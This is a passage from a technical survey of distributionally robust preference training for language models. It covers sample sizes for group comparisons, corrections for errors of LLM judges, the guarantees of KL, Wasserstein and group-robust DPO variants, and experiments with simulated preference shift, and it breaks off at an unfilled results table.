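Petrova and colleagues apply the method to HUMAINE with British and American census data. If $\theta_i$ is the baseline skill of language model $i$ and $u$ stands for the adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, the model's skill for the whole population is

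$$\theta_i^{\text{pop}} = \theta_i + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\Big(\sum_a w_a u_{i,a} + \sum_e w_e u_{i,e} + \sum_p w_p u_{i,p}\Big)$$

where $a$, $e$ and $p$ run over the age, ethnic and political groups, and each $w$ is a group's census share. The factor $1/\sqrt{3}$ keeps three sets of adjustments on the same scale as one. Age was the most important characteristic to get right. A model's rank within an age band differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, against 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups.

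Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank recommend that dataset builders define the target population first, recruit by quota, and keep the details needed for poststratification. Recruitment matters because weighting can't make up for groups missing from the sample. Poststratification also assumes, for example, that old people in the sample choose as other old people would, which is doubtful if those in the sample all take paid studies online.

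### How many people a test needs

Suppose a model predicts 70% of choices correctly in one group and 65% in another. To tell such a difference from chance, the usual formula for the number of comparisons per group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). With 0.70 and 0.65, the result is about 1,370 comparisons per group. A standard correction for counting in whole numbers raises it to about 1,410, so 1,400 is a fair rule. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this kind of calculation. Its documentation cites earlier work showing that standard test sets are too small to detect many of the differences that papers report.

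The formula assumes independent comparisons, but someone who likes short answers will like them again and again. If each person makes $m$ comparisons and any two by the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the requirement grows by the factor

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 20 comparisons per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The test then needs about 4,100 comparisons per group, which takes 205 people, or about 210 to leave a small margin. Money is usually better spent on more people than on more questions per person, because each extra question adds less information. At this correlation, 20 comparisons by one person are worth about seven independent ones, 67 are worth about nine, and no number of comparisons by one person is worth more than ten.

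The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the correction can be much larger. Miller gives an example from real data, using DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage made the standard error, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty, three times as large. In the common-items design, judgements are grouped by prompt as well as by person. We learn a lot from ten people judging the same pair, but only about that pair.

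By these standards, most country samples in public data are tiny. With PRISM's nine respondents from India, an accuracy of 65% would be uncertain by about 12 points either way. Kirk and colleagues found that even with random samples of 100 people, any of the top ten models might rank first. HUMAINE's smallest group has 1,848 comparisons, roughly one per person, which is enough to detect a five-point difference.

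Comparing two methods takes fewer people, because both models can face the same judgements and luck with easy or hard pairs largely cancels. Miller recommends analysing such paired differences wherever possible. Take the earlier example in which the models disagree on 15% of pairs and the robust model has a five-point advantage. It is right and DPO wrong on 10% of all pairs, with the reverse on 5%. For paired data the requirement is

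$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d - \Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

or about 460 independent comparisons. Showing that the advantage is larger in the target population than in the training population is harder, since both advantages are uncertain. If the true values are five points and zero, it takes about 930 comparisons in each population. With the same clustering as before, that is 2,700 comparisons from 135 people. Halving the advantage to 2.5 points roughly quadruples the numbers.

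Ties also increase the number of judgements a test needs. HUMAINE's participants declared a tie 10% of the time when asked which model won overall, but 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. At those rates, getting 1,400 clear choices would take about 1,560 judgements on the overall question and 4,000 on trust, ethics and safety.

A study that checks many groups also needs to allow for false alarms. If it tests 20 separate groups at the 5% level and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *evalci* adjusts for every comparison made, including those a researcher might have preferred not to report.

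### The ceiling on accuracy

A model that gives one prediction for a whole group can't reach 100% accuracy when people in the group disagree. In the mother-in-law example, 80% of group A prefer the firm script and 70% of group B prefer the other answer, so the model can be right at most 80% of the time in group A and 70% in group B. A score of 70% would be the best possible in group B but 10 percentage points below the maximum in group A.

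Disagreement also shrinks the advantage. Suppose the robust model predicts the majority's preference on every disputed pair. If these majorities are 80%, $q$ is 0.8 and the advantage on 15% of pairs is nine points. If they are 60%, the advantage is three points. A smaller gain in the target population may therefore mean that its members disagree more, and the method's predictions there may be as good as they could be.

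Researchers can estimate the ceiling from how often two people make the same choice. If two random members of a group agree on a share $a$ of pairs, the ceiling lies between $a$ and $(1+\sqrt{2a-1})/2$. It is at the upper limit when all pairs are equally contested, and at the lower limit when everyone agrees on some pairs and splits evenly on the rest. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites 73% agreement between annotators in earlier work on following instructions, which puts the ceiling there between 73% and 84%.

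With few raters, the size of the majority can overstate how much people agree. If five people chose between two options by tossing coins, the majority would still average 69%. A better check compares each person only with the other raters, as Alipour, Sen and colleagues did for ratings of offensive language in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024).

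People also give different answers when asked the same question twice. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged 75 of their pairs again after three days, without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% for choices they had first called "much better" and 59% for "slightly better", not far above the 50% expected by chance. Applied to one person asked twice, the formula above puts the ceiling between 68% and 80%, even for a model with perfect information about each person's leanings. With only ten people, the estimate is rough. The team then tested its reward model only on strong preferences, which raises the ceiling but leaves out the many cases where people barely care.

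A stricter response is to drop inconsistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues favour excluding or discounting answers with no real preference behind them, though they accept that an unstable choice can still carry information, since someone who picks an answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it. They found that filtering out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Such a filter could create or hide a difference between groups if it removed more people from one than from another. It would be prudent to apply one rule to every group and report the results with and without it.

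### From groups to individuals

Few members of a group match its average exactly. A win rate of 60% could mean that everyone prefers the robust model on 60% of prompts, or that 60% of people always prefer it and the others never do. The within-person correlation is zero in the first case and one in the second. At a correlation of 0.1, individuals' win rates would typically differ from 60% by about 15 points, so roughly a quarter of people would be better served by DPO.

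Inferring what a person wants from the average of their group is called the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski and colleagues tested how much knowing a rater's group improves predictions of their ratings. They trained a model on 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 Americans, with a separate output for each rater, then added components shared by raters of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. Predictions did not improve significantly, and components for randomly assigned groups did just as well. For women, the scores were 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. But the model had already learned from each rater's own ratings, so country or age may still be useful as a first guess for a new user with no history.

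Alipour and colleagues reached a similar result with about 220,000 ratings from five datasets. They asked what predicts whether a language model gives the same rating as a person. Gender and ethnicity explained very little, with a pseudo-R² of 0.015 (higher values mean a better fit). Adding how contested the text was, how easily the rater took offence and how closely the rater matched their group raised it to 0.213. This comparison somewhat favours the added measures, because they come from the ratings themselves. Still, the only demographic difference that held up in all five datasets was that models agreed more closely with White raters than with Black raters.

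These studies concern offensive language, and preferences between answers may behave differently. PRISM offers some evidence about those preferences. When people in its representative American sample chose among up to four models, the best single model was their top choice only 45% of the time. Even if a robust method wins on average in a new country, many people there will prefer something else.

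### Errors of model judges

Human judgements are expensive, so many evaluations use a language model as the judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out how its errors distort a win rate. Let $\pi$ be the share of comparisons in which people prefer the robust model, $q_1$ the judge's accuracy in those cases, and $q_0$ its accuracy when people prefer DPO. The judge reports a win rate of

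$$p = \pi q_1 + (1-\pi)(1-q_0)$$

Suppose 60% of people in both populations prefer the robust model. If the judge predicts preferences with 80% accuracy in the training population, it will pick the robust model 56% of the time. If its accuracy is only 60% in the target population, it will pick the robust model 52% of the time there. The robust method would seem to have lost most of its advantage in the target population, even though only the judge's accuracy differed. If the judge's errors favour one side, for example because it rates longer answers more highly, it can also show an advantage that does not exist.

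With some human labels, the formula can be turned round:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This recovers the 60% in both populations, but the denominator is 0.6 for the training population and 0.2 for the target. In the target population, an error of one point in the judge's reported win rate therefore becomes an error of five points in the corrected figure. The human labels are also a sample, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from both the labels and the judge's win rate.

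The labels also have to come from the target population. Correcting that population's 52% with the judge's accuracy in the training population gives 53%, but the true figure is 60%. Fiedler studied a similar mistake, using the same correction for two models. On a set of biology questions, the corrected result confidently favoured the worse model.

Poor judges are not rare. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a model that saw users' queries and stored details about them predicted 59.6% of their strong preferences, and it chose personalized replies far more often than the users did. Describing the person to the judge does not reliably help. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) gave five small open models every combination of the rater details available in five datasets. Agreement with human raters was generally highest with one to three details and fell when the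 prompt included them all. The details helped four of the five models predict toxicity ratings, but four of the five predicted politeness ratings best with no details. Larger models may do better, but establishing that requires comparing their judgments with those of people from the group in question.

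## What the theory of robust preference training guarantees

Plain DPO minimizes the average loss over its training records, which suits the people whose choices they contain. A robust method instead minimizes the loss in the worst case its designer has decided to consider. Let $P_0$ be the distribution that produced the training records, and let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the DPO loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on a record $z$, meaning a prompt, two answers and a choice. The robust objective is

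$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P:\, D(P,P_0)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are and $\rho$ is the radius. For any given model, the inner maximization looks for the distribution within the radius on which that model does worst. The outer minimization looks for the model whose worst case is least bad.

If the distribution of a new population's records is within the radius, then almost by definition the model's average loss there cannot exceed the maximum over all such distributions. Robust training aims to make that maximum as low as possible. It can still have a higher loss than plain DPO in a particular population, so the advantage $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ can be negative even in a population that the method covers.

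### What may change

Xu and colleagues allow the whole distribution of records to change, so the worst case may involve other prompts, other answers, other choices or all three. Their two methods measure distance differently. Kullback-Leibler DPO uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_z P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{P_0(z)}$$

which is zero when the distributions match and grows as $P$ puts more weight on records that are rare in $P_0$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Wasserstein DPO uses the least average distance over which one would have to move records to turn one distribution into the other. This requires a measure of how far apart two records are, but it allows records that merely resemble the training data.

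The stated aim of *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) is to protect against a change of prompts. However, its formula covers all distributions of complete records within a given total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), so it also allows people's choices to change.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) argues that such methods are too cautious, because the worst case may consist of prompts that hardly anyone would write. It also argues that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and answers but not about preferences, since people disagree and change their minds. Its method, DPO-PRO, keeps the prompts and answers fixed and varies only the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. Of these objectives, it comes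 closest to modelling preference shift in the strict sense.

Two further methods need a group label on every record. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) keeps each group's data as they are and changes only the groups' weights. TPO, proposed by Jian and Yang, allows for simultaneous changes in group weights, in prompts within a group and in choices within a group.

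| Method | What may change | Distance | Extra information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein DPO | whole records | Wasserstein | none |
| KL DPO | whole records | KL | none |
| Robust DPO (Mandal and colleagues) | prompts by intention, whole records in the formula | total variation | none |
| DPO-PRO | choices | chi-squared | the share of people preferring each answer |
| Group-robust preference optimization | group weights | none, any weights allowed | group labels |
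| TPO | group weights, prompts, choices | Wasserstein, with separate radii | group labels |

### Reweighting the records

Nobody can check every distribution within the radius. For KL DPO this is unnecessary, because the worst case consists of the training records with new weights:

$$w_i \propto \exp\big(\ell(z_i;\theta)/\tau\big)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour records with a high loss. Each training step computes the weights from the current losses and then lowers the weighted loss.

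For the two answers to the mother-in-law question, the score gap $M$ is $\beta$ times the difference between their scores, and it is positive when the model favours answer 1. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-M})$ on a record that prefers answer 1 and $M$ more on a record that prefers answer 2. With 75 of 100 annotators choosing answer 1, plain DPO ends at a gap of 1.10, where the two losses are 0.29 and 1.39. If $\tau$ is 1, each of the 25 dissenting records at that gap gets three times the weight of each of the other records, so the 25 together count as much as the 75. Training then narrows the gap, which brings the losses closer together and weakens the reweighting. The gap settles at 0.55, with 37% of the weight on the dissenters.

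The algorithm takes a temperature $\tau$ instead of a radius, and the radius that a given $\tau$ implies depends on the losses. For this pair, $\tau = 1$ corresponds to a KL distance of 0.03, and $\tau = 0.1$ corresponds to a distance of 0.12.

Mandal and colleagues also reweight records, within the small batch that each training step uses. Under total variation with radius $\rho$, the worst-case reweighting moves a share $\rho$ of the weight from the records with the lowest loss to the record with the highest. At a radius of 0.2, a single record carries more than a fifth of the weight in every step, and that record could reflect either a minority's sincere preference or a careless click.

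### Penalizing sensitivity

For Wasserstein DPO, Xu and colleagues use a known result that replaces the inner maximization with a penalty:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i;\theta)+\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\|\nabla_z\,\ell(z_i;\theta)\big\|^2}$$

The gradient $\nabla_z\,\ell$ measures how fast the loss rises as a record changes. The penalty is large when small changes to the records would raise the loss sharply, so training favours models that are less sensitive to the exact data. Text has no gradient, so in practice the calculation uses a numerical version of the record, such as the model's word embeddings. If we also treat the choice as a number between 0 and 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to it has the same size as the score gap $M$, so that part of the penalty discourages large gaps.

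TPO similarly searches for the small change in a prompt's embedding that raises the loss most, then trains on the altered prompt with the same two answers.

### Changing the choices

DPO-PRO starts from the share $q$ of people who prefer answer 1 and considers every share $p$ for which $(p-q)^2\le\rho\,q(1-q)$. The worst case lies at whichever end of this range contradicts the model. For a model that favours answer 1, it is

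$$\hat p = \max\big\{0,\; q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big\}$$

With $q$ at 75% and a radius of 0.1, the range is 61% to 89%. Training then proceeds as if 61% preferred answer 1, and the best score gap falls from 1.10 to 0.46. Kim and colleagues show that this is equivalent to adding a penalty on confidence to plain DPO. The penalty is strongest when people are divided and disappears when they are unanimous.

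The method requires a value for $q$, which can come from several annotators or from a model that outputs probabilities. With one choice per pair, as in HH-RLHF, $q$ is 0 or 1, the range has no width, and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values for users who want more robustness. Without that adjustment, the method offers no protection where the annotators all agree, even though people in another country might agree just as firmly on the opposite answer.

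TPO can cover that case, because it treats each recorded choice as certain and then lets a share of up to $r$ flip. A flipped choice costs $M$ more, so the worst-case loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-M})+r\,\max(M,0)$$

For a positive gap, the slope of this function is $r-1/(1+e^M)$. Setting it to zero gives the target margin, the score gap at which the loss is lowest:

$$M^\star=\log\frac{1-r}{r}\qquad\text{for } 0<r<\tfrac12$$

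With $r=0.1$, the target is $\log 9\approx 2.20$, the gap that plain DPO would learn if 90% of people had chosen the preferred answer. When $r$ is 0.5 or more, the target is zero. Plain DPO has no finite target when all the recorded choices for a pair agree, so it keeps widening the gap.

A finite target can still be extreme. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a gap of 2.20 multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. The same $r$ has a clearer effect on the pair with a 75–25 split, where it lowers the best gap from 1.10 to 0.73. The odds of answer 1 then rise by a factor of about 1,500, compared with 59,000 under plain DPO.

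### Changing the weights of groups

With $K$ labelled groups and a dataset $\mathcal{D}_g$ for each, Ramesh and colleagues solve

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_{g=1}^K \alpha_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_g)$$

where the weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. Since any weights are allowed, the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The algorithm approaches this gradually. At each step it draws a record, multiplies the weight of that record's group by an exponential of the loss, rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and updates the model using the new weight. A correction for group size prevents small groups from being neglected.

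Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's name or description to the prompt, which makes a large difference when groups disagree. In the running example, without this information, the model's worst-group loss is lowest at a score gap of zero. With it, the model can learn the right gap for each group, which is 1.39 for A, where 80% prefer answer 1, and −0.85 for B, where 30% do. This requires the developer to know each user's group when the model is in use.

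The method covers every mixture of its training groups, but not a country that supplied no data. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be too cautious and lower average performance, and they offer a version that balances caution against average performance. They also expect the method to have little advantage over standard methods when groups are equal in size and equally hard to learn.

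### What the convergence theorems prove

A training set is only a sample, so theorists ask how close the trained parameters come to those that unlimited data would give. For Wasserstein DPO, Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\big\|\hat\theta_n-\theta_\rho\big\|^2\le\sqrt{\frac{8K^2\log(2/\delta)}{\gamma^2\lambda^2 n}}$$

Here $\hat\theta_n$ is the robust solution from $n$ records, and $\theta_\rho$ is the robust solution for the whole training population. The constants $K$ and $\gamma$ depend on $\beta$ and on how large the parameters may be, and $\lambda$ measures data coverage. Taking the square root shows that the error shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$. KL DPO has the same rate, but its constant grows exponentially with the largest possible loss.

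For plain DPO, the error bound shrinks at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many records. The robust methods need sixteen times as many. These are upper bounds, and Xu and colleagues attribute the robust methods' slower rate to the difficulty of the proof, leaving open whether a better rate exists.

The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- **Log-linear policies.** The probability of an answer must be proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\psi(x,y))$, where the features $\psi$ are fixed. This describes a language model in which training changes only the last layer. Xu and colleagues say that their analysis extends to sufficiently smooth neural networks.
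- **Data coverage.** The features of the two answers must differ in every direction, by an amount that $\lambda$ measures, so that choices can reveal every parameter. This must hold for every distribution within the radius. A KL radius of 0.35, for example, allows the worst case to discard any chosen 29% of the data, and the rest must still provide coverage. The assumption therefore becomes harder to satisfy as the radius grows.

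The bound describes how the error shrinks, but is too loose to predict its size. Suppose there are 1,000 features, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the parameter vector has a length of at most 1. Any two permitted vectors are then at most 2 apart. Even with the best possible coverage, the theorem's 95% confidence bound falls below 2 only with more than about 17 billion records.

Jian and Yang prove a similar result for TPO under similar assumptions. Their error bound shrinks at a rate of $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of records in the smallest group. More American data therefore does not improve the bound if India is the smallest group. PRISM's nine respondents from India supply about 170 comparisons, and halving the bound would take about 2,700, or more than 140 people at PRISM's rate. The real requirement would be higher because the theorem assumes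 independent records within each group. The proof also fixes a penalty that the exact method would adjust to match the prompt radius. TPO's training algorithm fixes it too, so part of the protection depends on a number that the developer chooses by hand.

Other theorems concern the loss instead of the parameters. Mandal and colleagues show that robust DPO comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-case loss in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, each using about $1/\varepsilon^2$ records. Ramesh and colleagues show that, with their group method, the gap between the worst-group loss and its minimum shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$ over $T$ steps if the loss is convex and bounded. Both conditions hold when training changes only the last layer.

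All these theorems describe how well an algorithm solves the robust problem for a given training population. They use no data from the population the model will serve, so they cannot establish that this population lies within the radius.

### Which populations a radius covers

In the running example, 75% of annotators prefer answer 1. Consider two new populations, one in which 55% do and one in which 35% do. Their KL distances from the training population are

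$$0.55\log\frac{0.55}{0.75}+0.45\log\frac{0.45}{0.25}\approx 0.09$$

$$0.35\log\frac{0.35}{0.75}+0.65\log\frac{0.65}{0.25}\approx 0.35$$

A radius of 0.1 covers the first population and not the second. For a model that learns only this pair, the exact robust solutions give these average losses:

| KL radius | Score gap | Loss at 75% (training) | Loss at 55% | Loss at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
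| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 0.144 or more | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Robust training lowers the loss in both new populations, including the one outside the radius, by making the model less confident. Once the radius reaches 0.144, it includes a population split evenly between the answers, and the best robust model favours neither. A radius of 0.35 would cover the second population, but the model would then learn nothing about this pair. No radius makes the model favour answer 2, because the training population is always within the radius.

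A lower loss also does not mean that more people are satisfied. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives each answer half the time. Plain DPO then gives answer 1 almost always, while the robust model with a radius of 0.1 gives it 85% of the time. If the majority who prefer answer 1 shrinks to 55%, which the radius covers, the robust model satisfies slightly fewer people than plain DPO (about 53.5% compared with 55%). If the majority reverses and only 35% prefer answer 1, the robust model satisfies more people (39% compared with 35%), even though the radius does not cover that population.

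### Choosing the radius

The training records are identical in these two cases, so the developer cannot tell from them whether the radius should be 0.1 or 0.35. Testing on held-out records from the same annotators does not help, because it favours the radius that works best when the population stays the same. The developer needs judgements from the target population, or an assumption about how much it differs from the annotators' population. One reasonable approach would be to measure the distances between countries with data and assume that the new country is no further away.

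A single radius covers many different changes in preferences. For a whole dataset, the KL distance due to changed choices is an average over pairs. If the share of people choosing answer 1 falls from 75% to 35% on a quarter of pairs and stays the same on the rest, the distance is only about 0.09, so a radius of 0.1 covers the change. But the same radius also covers a fall from 75% to zero on 7% of pairs. Training guards against whichever change within the radius is worst for the model, and that change may not resemble the difference between two real populations.

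In experiments by Mandal and colleagues, a poor choice of radius reduced accuracy. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark for reward models was 72.3% with ordinary training, 72.9% at a total variation radius of 0.2 and 61.0% at a radius of 0.4. The shift from 75% to 35% also has a total variation distance of 0.4. For robust DPO, the best radius they tried was 0.8 on one test set from outside the training distribution and 0.4 on another. Even a developer with some outside data may therefore choose a radius that suits the wrong target, although these test sets do not represent populations with different tastes.

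### Missing preferences and shrinking radii

KL reweighting can give rare records more weight but cannot add new ones. If all 100 annotators chose the firm script, every reweighted version of the data would also be unanimous. A population in which even 1% prefer the other answer would be at an infinite KL distance, outside every radius. The same applies to a question that only people in the new country ask. Such gaps are less likely in large datasets, but are most likely to remain where annotators share a background that the users lack.

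The Wasserstein distance allows new records in principle, but the result that turns it into a gradient penalty requires a radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of records $n$ grows. With 100 times as much data, the radius should be a tenth as large. That suits protection against sampling error, because a larger sample represents its own population better. However, a difference in taste between Americans and Brazilians does not shrink when a developer collects more American data. If the developer keeps the radius large enough to cover that difference, the approximation error is not guaranteed to vanish as data accumulate, so the cited result does not show that the penalty still matches the worst case.

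### Robustness without group labels

Despite these limits, the methods of Xu and colleagues have a practical advantage over group-robust training, as their paper points out. The methods need no group labels because they use a single dataset that already mixes many people's preferences. A developer could therefore apply KL DPO to the anonymous votes in compar:IA, but the method of Ramesh and colleagues would need the voters' countries or ages.

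Without labels, however, the reweighting gives more weight to whoever disagrees with the majority on a given pair, whether or not they belong to the group the developer wants to serve. Of the 25 annotators who reject the firm script in the example, 18 are in group A and seven are in group B. With a temperature of 1, group B's share of the total weight rises only from 10% to 13%, although 90% of the new users are in group B.

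## Experiments with simulated preference shift

A developer with no annotators in Brazil can test a model on preferences that differ from the training data by using software to generate both the training and the test preferences. The experimenter labels the training pairs by one criterion, then tests the model on a different one. The main experiments on Wasserstein DPO, KL DPO and TPO all use this method.

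### Mixing two scores

Suppose that one program rates answers for directness and another rates them for family harmony, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Call the two scores $r_1$ and $r_2$. The experimenter mixes them with a weight $a$:

$$r_a(x,y) = a\,r_1(x,y) + (1-a)\,r_2(x,y)$$

Only harmony counts at $a=0$, and only directness counts at $a=1$. The experimenter labels all the training pairs at one value of $a$ and tests the trained model at other values.

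Of the two answers to the mother-in-law question, the firm script scores 0.9 for directness and 0.3 for harmony, and the other scores 0.4 for directness and 0.7 for harmony.

| Weight $a$ | Firm script | Rival | Higher score | Share preferring the firm script under Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.67 | rival | 42% |
| 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.57 | tie | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.46 | firm script | 58% |

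The preference flips at $a = 0.44$. If the firm script leads by $d_1$ on the first score and by $d_2$ on the second (here 0.5 and −0.4), the tipping point is

$$a^\star = \frac{-d_2}{d_1-d_2}$$

An answer that is better on both scores is preferred at every value of $a$, so changing $a$ can reverse a preference only when each answer is better on one score. We therefore can't judge the size of a simulated shift from the weights alone. Even a large change in $a$, such as from 0.1 to 0.8, reverses few preferences if the two scores usually agree.

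The size of the shift also depends on how the experimenter turns scores into labels. If the higher score always wins, the preference for this pair reverses completely. If the experimenter draws labels from the Bradley-Terry model, the share choosing the firm script rises only from 42% to 58%. Because scores range from 0 to 1, two scores can differ by at most one point, so under this model at most 73% of simulated people can agree.

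### From fear to anger

The clearest test by Xu and colleagues uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They trained one copy to detect five emotions in short texts, with 84% accuracy, and used its outputs for anger and fear as the two scores. A second copy received the first four tokens (words or parts of words) of a text and wrote two continuations. The training labels came from a mixture with $a=0.1$, so fear carried 90% of the weight. In the main text they describe these labels as Bradley-Terry draws, but in the appendix they say only that the mixed score determined the choice. If the labels involved no random draw, the shift would be much larger.

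Plain DPO did best when the test weight was close to the training weight, and got worse as the test weight moved towards anger. Wasserstein DPO and KL DPO stayed roughly stable across the range and beat plain DPO under shift. Multiplying the scores, using $r_1^a\,r_2^{1-a}$, instead of adding them produced the same pattern.

A little algebra shows what this stability involves. If a model's result is the average mixed score of the text it writes, as the setup suggests, then in the additive version

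$$\text{average score at } a = a \times \text{average anger} + (1-a) \times \text{average fear}$$

This is a straight line in $a$, so a model's average fear and anger scores determine its result at every test weight. Suppose a model trained with plain DPO writes text that averages 0.8 for fear and 0.2 for anger. Its score falls from 0.74 at $a=0.1$ to 0.26 at $a=0.9$. A model that averages 0.55 and 0.5 falls only from 0.55 to 0.51. A robust model with a flat line has therefore moved less far toward the training preference for fear, without learning what angry users want. This agrees with the theory, where robust training made the model less confident but never reversed its preference.

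### Nineteen scores from one reward model

For a more realistic version, Xu and colleagues used ArmoRM, a reward model that rates each answer on 19 objectives, such as honesty, verbosity and safety, and also gives an overall score. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, wrote two answers to each prompt from HelpSteer2. The team then made three training sets, each labelled with an equal mixture of two objectives:

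- truthfulness and complexity
- helpfulness and coherence
- correctness and helpfulness

They tested every model on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and the overall ArmoRM score. Both robust methods beat plain DPO on all five measures with every training set. In further tests with similar pairs of objectives, they trained at $a=0.5$ and tested at seven weights from 0 to 1. The robust methods again did better.

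With the third training set, a win on all five tests is hard to interpret because the set's two objectives, correctness and helpfulness, are among those tests. A model that beats plain DPO on both also beats it on their equal mixture, which is what the training labels rewarded. The robust methods therefore had an advantage even without a shift ($\Delta_{\text{train}}$ was positive), and some or all of their gain on the other objectives may come from better training in general. The emotion experiment is stronger evidence of robustness because the advantage there appeared as the criterion shifted.

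ArmoRM both labelled the training data and graded the results. Its 19 scores come from one network, so they probably share some errors. For instance, if ArmoRM overrates long answers, a model that writes at length could score well on several objectives, including ones it wasn't trained on.

The published Wasserstein penalty contains the square root of an average over many records, which was too noisy to compute on the small batches that each processor handles. The team's code instead drops the square root and penalizes each record separately. The convergence theorem applies to the exact method, so it doesn't directly apply to the models in these experiments.

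### Scores on a general leaderboard

Xu and colleagues also trained Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters on ArmoRM's overall score. Each model wrote ten answers per prompt, and the best and worst became a training pair. They tested the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a collection of six standard benchmarks. The table gives their results for the 8B model, in percent, next to Jian and Yang's results for plain DPO with the same base model.

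| Benchmark | Plain DPO (Xu and colleagues) | KL DPO, $\tau=0.005$ | KL DPO, $\tau=0.01$ | Plain DPO (Jian and Yang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 62 | 72 | 75 | 75.4 |
| Varied hard tasks (BBH) | 50 | 51 | 51 | 51.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 3 | 24 | 22 | 19.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29 | 29 | 31 | 30.0 |
| Multistep reasoning (MuSR) | 44 | 34 | 36 | 38.0 |
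| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 33 | 37 | 37 | 36.8 |

KL DPO gained 13 points on instruction following at the better setting and about 20 on mathematics, but lost 8 to 10 on multistep reasoning. Most of that loss came from two of the three reasoning tasks. For example, accuracy fell from 40% to 26% on questions about where objects had been placed.

The last column suggests that much of the gain reflects a weak baseline. Jian and Yang's plain DPO matches KL DPO on instructions and comes close on mathematics. The two studies used different training data, and Xu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, a tenth of Jian and Yang's value. The lower value lets the model move much further from its starting point. Xu and colleagues' plain DPO also fell from 62% to 53% on instructions between the second and fourth passes through the data, so KL DPO may simply have prevented some of the damage from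 training too far.

Wasserstein DPO's gains on the leaderboard were smaller, and they did not carry over to another team's setup. With the 1B model, Xu and colleagues improved instruction following from 48% under plain DPO to 52% under Wasserstein DPO. When Jian and Yang ran Wasserstein DPO on their own data, instruction following fell from 51.3% to 47.9%.

Even a reliable gain on this leaderboard would be little evidence of how well a method handles preference shift. A mathematics problem has one right answer, and IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer obeys instructions such as a word limit, so the same answer would get the same mark in Brazil and the United States. The leaderboard shows whether preference tuning has damaged a model's abilities, but it doesn't measure anyone's preferences.

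### Four shifts in one benchmark

Jian and Yang rebuilt the emotion test so that they could change its parts separately. They started from two models that already follow instructions, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, and had each write eight continuations of every prompt. The highest and lowest scorers formed a pair, and the team discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.02. In training, fear had a weight of 0.8 and anger 0.2. They then created four shifts:

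- For the group shift, a clustering algorithm (K-means) sorted the texts into six groups by similarity. The groups made up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the training data but equal shares of the test data.
- For the prompt shift, a program replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym, from a list covering six words such as "happy" and "afraid".
- For the preference shift, the weights of fear and anger changed places.
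- The combined shift applied all three changes together.

Each cell gives the average accuracy and then the worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| Test | Qwen, plain DPO | Qwen, TPO | Llama, plain DPO | Llama, TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
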